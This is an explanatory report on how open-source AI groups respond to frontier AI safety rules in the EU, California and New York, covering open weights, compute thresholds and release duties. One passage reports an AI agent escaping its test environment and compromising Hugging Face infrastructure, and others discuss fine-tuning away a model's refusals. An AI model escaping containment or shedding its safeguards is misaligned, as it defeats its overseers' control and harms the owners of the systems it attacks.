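# How open-source organisations respond to frontier AI safety regulation

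## Open models, the organisations that speak for them and the rules at issue

Frontier AI safety regulation consists of laws, bills and government orders meant to keep the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, from causing or enabling mass deaths or very costly damage. Most of these rules put duties on the developer, meaning whoever trains the model. Open-source organisations are the nonprofits, research groups and foundations that publish AI models, software or data for anyone to use, or that defend the practice. They have commented on AI rules since at least spring 2023, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Many of their complaints arise because lawmakers tend to picture a company that trains a model, runs it on its own computers and can switch it off. When a project publishes its model, other people run their own copies, and nobody can switch them all off.

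### What an open release contains

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts these numbers little by little until the output improves. To run the finished model, a computer combines the user's input with the weights, following a fixed plan of calculation called the architecture. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that overlay the architecture to produce an output from a given input. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but the resulting weights are only a set of files, and anyone who has the files, suitable hardware and a program to run them can run the model.

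A developer who releases a model openly publishes its weights, which are essential for running it. The developer may also publish inference code, which runs the model, and, less often, the training code used to produce it. The release may include information about the training data (what it was, where it came from and how the developer filtered it), and occasionally the data itself. A licence sets the legal terms on which other people may use these materials.

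Once the weights are on the internet, anyone can copy them and run the model without telling the developer. Anyone can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on a modest amount of new data. The resulting derivative model may work better in a new language or comply with requests that the original refused. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, by the American Action Forum, a US think tank. A developer who finds a fault can take down the original page and publish a better version, but cannot change or remove the copies other people have made. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts large software projects and supports open release, conceded in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that released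 weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that modified versions can be difficult to trace.

The weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, and they receive only the answers. The company can therefore watch for misuse, close an account, or replace a faulty model for every user on the same day. These controls depend on keeping the weights secret, because someone who stole them could run the model independently of the company, just as anyone who downloads an open model can.

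An incident that Hugging Face disclosed in 2026 shows the difference in practice. According to the American Action Forum, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but its safety filters blocked the work. They then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on their own machines and finished the analysis without sending sensitive data outside. The Linux Foundation cites the case as proof that open models are defensive assets, and says that the defenders succeeded only because they had one. A single blocked request cannot establish that much, since a provider could loosen its filters for verified defenders. The case does show that a provider cannot refuse requests from users who hold the weights, and this applies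 to attackers as well as defenders.

Open models matter more to frontier regulation because they are close behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September 2026, measured by the length of task that models can complete. Many developers of open models are also outside the reach of the legislatures debating these rules. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter does not count requests sent directly to developers, so its figures probably overstate the open share of all AI use.

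### Open-weight models and open-source AI

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The OSI reserves the term for something stricter, and in October 2024 it released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An AI system meets the definition if its developer makes it available in a way that gives everyone four freedoms:

- to use the system for any purpose, without having to ask permission;
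- to study how it works and inspect its components;
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- to share it with others, modified or not, for any purpose.

The freedom to modify a system is of little use without the right materials. For ordinary software, that means source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) recounts in its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that nobody had a clear answer for AI, so it worked one out with volunteers in a public drafting process. Under the resulting definition, the developer must provide three things. The first is the weights and other parameters, on terms that the OSI approves. The second is the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. The third is "data information", enough detail about the training data for a skilled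 person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes a full description of all the data and how the developer obtained and selected it, a list of the publicly available data and where to find it, and a similar list of data obtainable from third parties, including for a fee.

A developer can therefore satisfy the definition without sharing all the training data. The law often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, and the Open Source Initiative argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The initiative's explanatory page is slightly stricter than the definition. It says that data which anyone may freely reshare "must be shared", while the definition requires only a list of such data. Some critics, including the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open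 Source AI”* (2024), regard the training data as the model's real source code and consider the definition far too lax.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most such models don't meet the definition of open-source AI because their developers don't release the training code or information about the training data. Some also fail because of their licences, which may forbid certain uses or users.

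| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source AI under the OSI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay on the company's servers | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download them, on OSI-approved terms |
| Training code | Secret | Usually secret | Public and complete |
| Training data | Usually secret | Usually little information | Full description, with sources for whatever is obtainable |
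| Permitted uses | The company decides | Depends on the licence | Any purpose |
| After release | The company can end access | Copies remain | Copies remain |

While the OSI was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Five passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. Three others, BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon, would probably have passed with different licences. The OSI calls these results part of a learning process and does not certify models. Incomplete releases remain common. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI wants. Complete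 releases do exist. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code.

None of the five models that passed was near the frontier when the volunteers tested it. The open models that frontier laws are likely to reach are open-weight and come mainly from companies, while the nonprofits train much smaller models or none. Much of what the nonprofits have argued about these laws therefore concerns models that others release and that their communities build on. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of the site's downloads, so a rule that delayed a few releases could affect many users.

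How much the distinction matters to a safety law depends on the provision. In the same essay, the OSI contends that weights alone do not provide the access needed to use, study, share and modify a system. That seems too strong for use and sharing, since the OSI says elsewhere that weights under an approved licence let people fine-tune, adapt and deploy a model. Outsiders who have only the weights cannot retrace the training, which makes it harder to find out where a bias or an error came in. That loss matters for a provision meant to reward transparency, but not for one about recalling models, because nobody can take back released weights, however well the model is documented.

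The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition does not cover safety. The OSI treats responsible development and government regulation as a separate discussion. But under the first freedom, a developer legally required to forbid certain uses in the licence could no longer offer the model as open-source AI in the OSI's sense. The OSI also leaves open whether copyright covers weights, so it refers to approved "terms" for weights and approved "licenses" for code.

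### Who speaks for open source

The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, is a California public benefit corporation with charitable tax status. Besides keeping the definitions, it approves software licences, meets lawmakers, answers public consultations and leads the Open Policy Alliance, a coalition of nonprofits that want a say in US policy. Katie Steen-James, its senior US policy manager, says in its *Open Source Software, Public Policy, and the Stakes of Getting It Right* that the organisation takes no position on whether governments should regulate AI, though it does take positions on the details. She wants any liability to rest with those who deploy a system, and she objects to restrictions on downstream use that make no allowance for open source.

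Creative Commons, also a US charity, maintains the Creative Commons licences, standard terms under which authors have let others reuse tens of billions of works. It is developing "CC signals", meant to guide how AI developers reuse such material. It has worked with other open-source groups on the AI Act.

The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other projects, including the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts software that developers use to train both open and closed models. Its *Bylaws* (2024) define it as an Oregon mutual benefit corporation in the US tax category for business leagues. They allow each top-tier member to appoint one of its own employees, officers or directors to the board, up to a total of twenty appointees. In July 2026 the foundation signed an open letter with Cisco, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies urging policymakers to encourage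 open frontier models and not restrict them. Its statements on AI law carry the weight of a large nonprofit, but its paying members have products that those laws could affect.

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2003, owns the companies that make the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird email program, as well as Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source tools for AI developers. Mozilla works on policy through advocacy, research and grants, including $50,000 in 2024 for Open Future's work on the AI Act's rules about disclosing training data.

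Two of the groups build AI resources themselves. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. Its 15 staff and their volunteers produce the Pythia models, training software and openly licensed text collections, and study safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open-weight models. EleutherAI describes the technology as highly promising and potentially dangerous, and it takes part in policy debates mostly through research and joint statements. LAION, a registered association in Hamburg, publishes datasets, models and tools. It is best known for very large image collections such as Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion pairs of images and text. In April 2023 it sent the European Parliament an open letter, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), warning that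 the draft AI Act could stifle open research.

Open Future is a Dutch foundation that works full time on European policy and trains no models. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) deals mainly with public investment in AI, copyright, and shared digital resources such as registries of freely usable works, rather than catastrophic risk. The foundation also helped organise an open letter on the legal obstacles facing European open-source AI developers, and the European Commission replied.

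These nonprofits often act together with companies. In July 2023 Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper on the draft AI Act with Hugging Face and GitHub. GitHub presented the paper in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023). Hugging Face runs the model-sharing site mentioned above, which holds more than two million models, and GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, runs a site where programmers store and share code. Unlike charities, both companies have a commercial interest in people continuing to publish on their sites, though this does not make their arguments wrong.

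Companies including IBM, Meta, Intel, Sony and Dell launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 together with universities, startups and foundations, as Weiss (2023) reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*. The Alliance later set up a separate advocacy association, again in the tax category for business leagues, and named IBM's Anthony Annunziata and a representative of Meta as its first co-chairs. In the association's letter to New York's legislative leaders opposing the state's RAISE bill, the AI Alliance described its members as "representatives of the open source AI community". Companies that publish their own open-weight models make up a good part of that representation.

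### The rules at issue

- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047).
- September 2025: Newsom signs California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amends in 2026.
- June 2026: President Donald Trump signs an executive order on AI.
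- During 2026: members of the US Congress put forward several federal bills on frontier AI.

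## Who is covered: thresholds of computation, cost and revenue

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that developers can apply before training starts. Developers can't measure a model's capabilities until it exists, but they plan and pay for the computation in advance. Frontier laws therefore use the number of operations in training as their main test. Some add a threshold for training cost or the developer's revenue. The choice between cost and revenue matters to nonprofits, because a research group may raise a large grant for computing while earning almost nothing.

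### The thresholds in the legal texts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, set thresholds for both computation and cost. It would have applied to anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model would have counted if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. An earlier version, which a California Assembly committee analysed, had no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The bill did not exempt nonprofits. Its definition of a "person" included associations, other nongovernmental organisations and any "group of persons acting in concert", which could describe a team of volunteers.

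New York's legislators began with a similar design. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first passed, imposed duties only on a "large developer", defined as someone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Frontier models also included smaller models made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output until it has similar abilities) if that training cost more than $5 million. A lab that distilled a single model for $6 million would still have had no duties, because its total spending was far below $100 million.

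*California SB 53* (2025) dropped the cost test. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some disclosure duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. People who fine-tune someone else's frontier model do not become frontier developers unless they use that much computation themselves. New York adopted the same definitions in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), Governor Hochul signed this amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

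The EU sets its thresholds by training computation, not cost or revenue. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training computation above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about that much to train a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the presumption is wrong, but the extra obligations apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission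 can also designate a model below this threshold as posing a systemic risk.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Test for modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | None | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | Distillation from a frontier model for over $5 million |
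| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The modifier must itself use over 10^26 FLOP |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The modifier must itself use over 10^26 FLOP |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Over 10^23 FLOP suggests a general-purpose model; over 10^25 FLOP, presumed systemic risk | None | More than a third of the original model's computation |

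### Where open projects fall

A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of the computation that went into a language model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the weights. Tokens are the words and parts of words that software splits the training text into. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

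EleutherAI trained its largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The Swiss public model Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

- Pythia: 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP
- Apertus: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Pythia's training compute is about a fifth of the EU's lower threshold. It would have exceeded the threshold in the Commission's draft guidelines, which was 10^22 FLOP according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A model's size is a poor guide to whether it crosses the threshold. The trade publication PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists the guidelines' own examples, which have between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than Pythia. Training them still required between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, because developers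 now train small models on much more text.

Training Apertus took roughly 63 per cent of the computation set as the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The same model would have crossed the threshold if trained on 24 trillion tokens, as would a 112-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text as Apertus. The American threshold is sixteen times the computation Apertus used. A public project could therefore become subject to the EU's heaviest duties with its next model and still be far from those of California or New York.

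In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, and the formula counts only the parameters that the token uses. Training a model with a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what Apertus needed. Some very large open-weight models may therefore stay under the EU threshold.

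People who modify open models are less likely to be covered, because their threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original. If they continue training a model without changing its size, that equals a third of the original training tokens, or about 100 billion for Pythia and 5 trillion for Apertus. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A modifier who does reach the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data, according to the European Commission. The original developer can keep training the model without creating a new one because, as Orrick explains, the one-third test applies only to downstream actors.

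A modifier who doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, can use a fallback threshold, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* by the law firm Slaughter and May. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier compares the computation used for the new training with a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is over half of all the computation that went into Apertus, so community projects are unlikely to reach it by accident.

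### Fixed numbers and cheaper computing

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, that computing was advancing so quickly that startups, researchers and universities would soon pass the bill's threshold. They also objected that, from 2027, a state agency would have broad latitude to decide which models the bill covered. They asked that the law require regular updates to the criteria, in consultation with the open-source community and others, and wanted regulators to relax the criteria as models proved not to cause critical harms.

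Supporters of the bill answered the first complaint by pointing to the cost test. The blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* put the practical cut-off at $100 million of computing to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune a model that had cost that much to train. The arithmetic supports this reply. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, every 10^18 operations cost $1. If that price fell to 50 cents, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and the bill would not apply, so developers could use up to twice as much computation before it covered them. At $1, the final training run would have cost about $6 million for Apertus and about $22,000 for Pythia. A startup might well raise $100 million for one training run, but it would hardly be the kind of small business the letter was worried about.

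The computation test for fine-tuning was enough to keep small modifiers out, so the $10 million floor initially had no effect. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the 3 × 10^25 operations in the test already cost $30 million. The floor would have begun to matter only once the price had fallen by two thirds.

Lawmakers moved some way towards the nonprofits' position on the agency's latitude. Under the final text, the Government Operations Agency had to update both computation thresholds every year from 2027, so that they applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. It had to consider input from the open-source community, and a new Board of Frontier Models, with one of its nine seats reserved for a member of that community, had to approve the result. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech points out that the agency could not change the dollar amounts, which rose with inflation. Even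 if the agency had cut the computation threshold to a hundredth of its level, the bill would not have covered a newly trained model costing less than $100 million.

When the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla still objected that it lacked "statutory requirements for updating thresholds as AI proves safe". Read literally, this overlooks the yearly update. Mozilla was right in a narrower sense, since the agency didn't have to raise a threshold after years without harm and could have lowered one. But a small open project had little to fear from a lower threshold, because the cost floor was fixed.

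SB 53 has less protection against falling prices and gives agencies less discretion. It has no cost test, so smaller developers could reach its threshold of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. At 10 cents per 10^18 operations, a $10 million training run would be enough. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, again with input from the open-source community, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation, according to supporters' statements in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Removing that power eliminated the risk that an official would lower the threshold, but it also means that raising the threshold requires a new law.

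In the EU, the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technological developments make this necessary, which is close to the duty that Mozilla and its partners asked for. The Commission has been slow to act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Because the Commission decides when a change is necessary, this duty gives open projects much less certainty than an automatic cost floor would.

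### Computation as a measure of risk

The AI Alliance (2025) opposed the first version of the RAISE Act and called the number of operations "a bad proxy for actual risk". It argued that as training methods improve, developers can build more powerful models with less computation, and that small models already compete with the largest ones. The mixture-of-experts example above supports this argument, because two models may use very different amounts of computation without a proportional difference in capability.

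The argument is sound as far as it goes, but if a small model can be as dangerous as a big one, the natural remedy is to cover small models too, including many open ones, which the Alliance would probably not want. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. New York's $5 million threshold for distilled models was an early attempt to deal with efficient small models, but the 2026 amendment removed it. The EU deals with them by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25.

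A test of capabilities would track danger better, but it would be harder on small developers, who would have to run expensive evaluations to find out whether the law applied to them. With a computation threshold, nearly all of them can rule themselves out with one multiplication. In its yearly review under SB 53, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. Open projects are easier for outsiders to check because anyone can count the parameters in published weights and, if the developer also states the number of tokens, repeat the calculation.

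Such thresholds also give companies an incentive to stay below them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that observers worry companies will train models using just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. SB 53 blocks the simplest ways of doing this by counting a developer's later fine-tuning towards the computation total and its affiliates' income towards the revenue total. A company could still avoid the revenue threshold by moving its model-training unit into a nonprofit, but only if it actually gave up control of it.

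### What a revenue test does for nonprofits and their suppliers

Few research nonprofits will ever take in $500 million a year, but one that trained a frontier model would still be a frontier developer in California and New York. It would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that it would impose "no burden on smaller companies". That slightly understates what the final text requires, though in both states only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

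New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test reduced the duties of some developers and added duties for others. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the amendment as narrowing the class of large developers. A nonprofit that spent $150 million in grants on one frontier model would have had all the duties under the 2025 version and now has only the lighter ones. But a developer that trains a frontier model for $60 million would have had no duties under the 2025 version and now has the lighter ones. The revenue test also favours a startup that has billions from investors but few customers, which is harder to justify on safety grounds.

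A nonprofit developer must count the revenue of any business it controls, because affiliates' revenue counts towards the threshold. Affiliates are organisations that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. If the Mozilla Foundation trained a frontier model, it would have to count the revenue of the company that makes Firefox. A corporate donor's revenue would not count unless the donor controlled the nonprofit. Neither state's law defines gross revenue, so it is unclear whether grants count.

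New York exempts academic research at accredited universities, but the amendment limits the exemption to universities in the state. Neither EleutherAI, which is a research institute, nor the Swiss consortium could use it. The amendment also removed a risk for foundations that take over other people's projects. Under the 2025 version, anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its large developer, so a foundation that accepted a donated model could have taken on the developer's duties. Downloading a model under an ordinary open licence would not have had that effect, because the original developer keeps its rights.

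The revenue test does not directly help people who build on a large company's open-weight models. Under both state laws, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so a company with revenue above $500 million has the heavier duties even if it gives the weights away. The AI Alliance warned that startups would lose the open models they depend on if regulation led the leading developers to stop or restrict such releases. Exempting the startups themselves would not prevent this. Companies with smaller revenues, including some of the Chinese startups that publish strong open-weight models, would have only the lighter duties if they passed 10^26 operations. How far the larger companies would restrict their releases depends on what the law requires of them beforehand.

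## Duties before release: California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so a duty to make a model safe before release burdens open projects more than companies with closed models. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both required tests and a written safety plan, and both banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York repealed the RAISE Act's ban in March 2026.

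### What SB 1047 required

Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in August 2024. Its duties concerned "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
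- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The first duties applied before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and how the tests accounted for changes others might later make to the model. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and make senior staff responsible for following it.

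Once the model was trained, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that any harm could be traced back to the model. The developer could not release the model if it or a derivative still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of a release and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

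Developers did not need official approval to release a model under SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, stressed that the bill had no licensing regime and called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Developers made their own judgement, which the Attorney General could challenge in court. A developer could be fined for breaking the safety rules only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

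Most of these steps were about as demanding for an open project as for a closed one, but accounting for removed safeguards was harder. The bill required tests to take into account "post-training modifications", which it defined to include removing a model's safeguards. A company that keeps its weights secret can answer that outsiders cannot make this change and that it watches for misuse, but a developer who publishes weights has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals and must assess the model in that condition.

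### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Senator Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much stricter. Before training a model, the developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, meaning one that made critical harm significantly easier to cause. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. A developer that could exclude this possibility certified so under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to follow all the rules and could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

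By June 5 the standard had become "reasonable assurance", which the California Legislature defined only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Later that month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), proposed abolishing the exemption for models that developers had judged safe, partly because developers had to claim it before the model existed. Earlier drafts also required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee worried that this might only oblige them to try, so its amendment prohibited release outright.

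On August 15 Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. He wrote that because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm, developers should have to take the care that a reasonable person would take in their position. The new standard concerned the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a developer who tested competently and still missed a danger would have had a much better defence. A court would have looked at the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

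The amendment softened some parts of the bill, but the ban on release still depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed, and its wording did not mention the developer's care. A careful developer who misjudged a model might therefore have met the other duties and still broken the ban. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives little guidance, since it defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable.

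Wiener and the committees also changed who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. The first version of the bill held the original developer responsible no matter how much someone else had retrained the model. Later versions set a threshold beyond which whoever retrained the model became the developer of a new one and took over the duties.

| Version of SB 1047 | Main standard for the developer | When a modifier took over the duties |
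|---|---|---|
| As introduced, February 2024 | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or follow the full rules | Never |
| June 5, 2024 | Reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability, or follow the full rules | No longer a derivative above 25 per cent of the original training computation |
| Committee's version, June 2024 | Reasonable assurance, with no exemption | From 3 × 10^25 operations |
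| As passed, August 2024 | Reasonable care | From 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |

The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could carry this responsibility. Leaked figures, which the committee considered roughly right, indicated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. The bill required the original developer to guarantee the model's safety even after retraining that used up to nearly a third of the original computation. For GPT-4, that would be about 20 million times the amount of retraining at which behaviour starts to change. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, but it kept the rule and left the new state agency to adjust the threshold later.

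The $10 million floor appears to have introduced a drafting error. Read literally, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all fine-tuned copies. The sponsors' summary treats any modified version as a derivative, and a court would probably have done the same, because the bill required courts to interpret it liberally. Either way, the developer's tests had to cover later fine-tuning.

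### A stranger retrains a released model

Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, teaches it to refuse help with cyberattacks, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes the refusals and makes the model better at hacking. The stranger then follows the model's precise instructions to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage.

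The February version of SB 1047 placed all the safety duties on the company and none on a stranger who retrained its model for an attack, although the attack itself would be a crime. If the company could not exclude a hazardous capability, it had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative. It also had to impose reasonable requirements on people who made derivatives, presumably through the licence, which an attacker would ignore. The company could have been confident of complying only if the model was of little use for such an attack even after retraining.

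The version passed in August also placed all the duties on the company and none on the stranger, because the stranger had spent far less than $10 million. But the Attorney General would have had more to prove, including that the release had materially enabled the attack. In their summary, the sponsors expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, for instance with another model. The Attorney General would also have had to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, or that the risk had been unreasonable when it released the model.

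The outcome would probably have depended on the company's own tests. If experts it had paid to fine-tune the model for hacking had found that it added little to existing tools, the company would have had a good defence despite the damage. If they had found that cheap fine-tuning turned the model into a capable hacking tool, the company could not lawfully have posted the weights, even if it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It might still have been able to offer the model through an API, with monitoring and strict limits on fine-tuning.

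Under SB 1047, someone other than the publisher who spent $40 million fine-tuning a model with 4 × 10^25 operations would have become a developer with their own duties. That rule would rarely have relieved the publisher of responsibility when someone removed a model's safeguards, because removing them costs very little.

The February version of SB 1047 came close to being a "de facto ban", as the AI Alliance later called New York's bill. Few developers of a frontier model could have ruled out every capability that an expert might bring out by fine-tuning, and those who could not had no reliable way to safeguard published weights. The phrase overstates the August version, which prohibited open release only where the model, once modified, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The sponsors wanted to stop exactly those releases. Critics conceded in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter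 on California Bill SB 1047* that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but they predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

That prediction depended on how companies would respond to an uncertain rule. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued in July 2024 that lawyers at a company like Meta would advise against releasing weights if some readings of the law meant millions of dollars in liability. The article also found it unclear whether a company could defend a release by pointing to its benefits, such as helping defenders find security flaws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, told Understanding AI that if the law stopped Meta, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". His reply works if the law stops only dangerous releases, but the worry was that a company unsure of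 the rule would also hold back safe ones.

### The letter of August 8, 2024

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener a week before his last major amendments, about the text then before the Assembly. The two nonprofits and the company supported the goal of responsible development, praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, and agreed that developers and others share responsibility for safety. They also said that open models make it easier for researchers and regulators to check whether a model complies with the law. But they wanted significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure".

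They thought "reasonable assurance" was too open-ended because the bill specified only what the phrase did not mean, and they asked the legislature to define it together with open-source developers, academics and businesses. Wiener dropped the phrase a week later. "Reasonable care" is also a general standard, but one that courts have long experience applying. They do not have that experience with the release of model weights.

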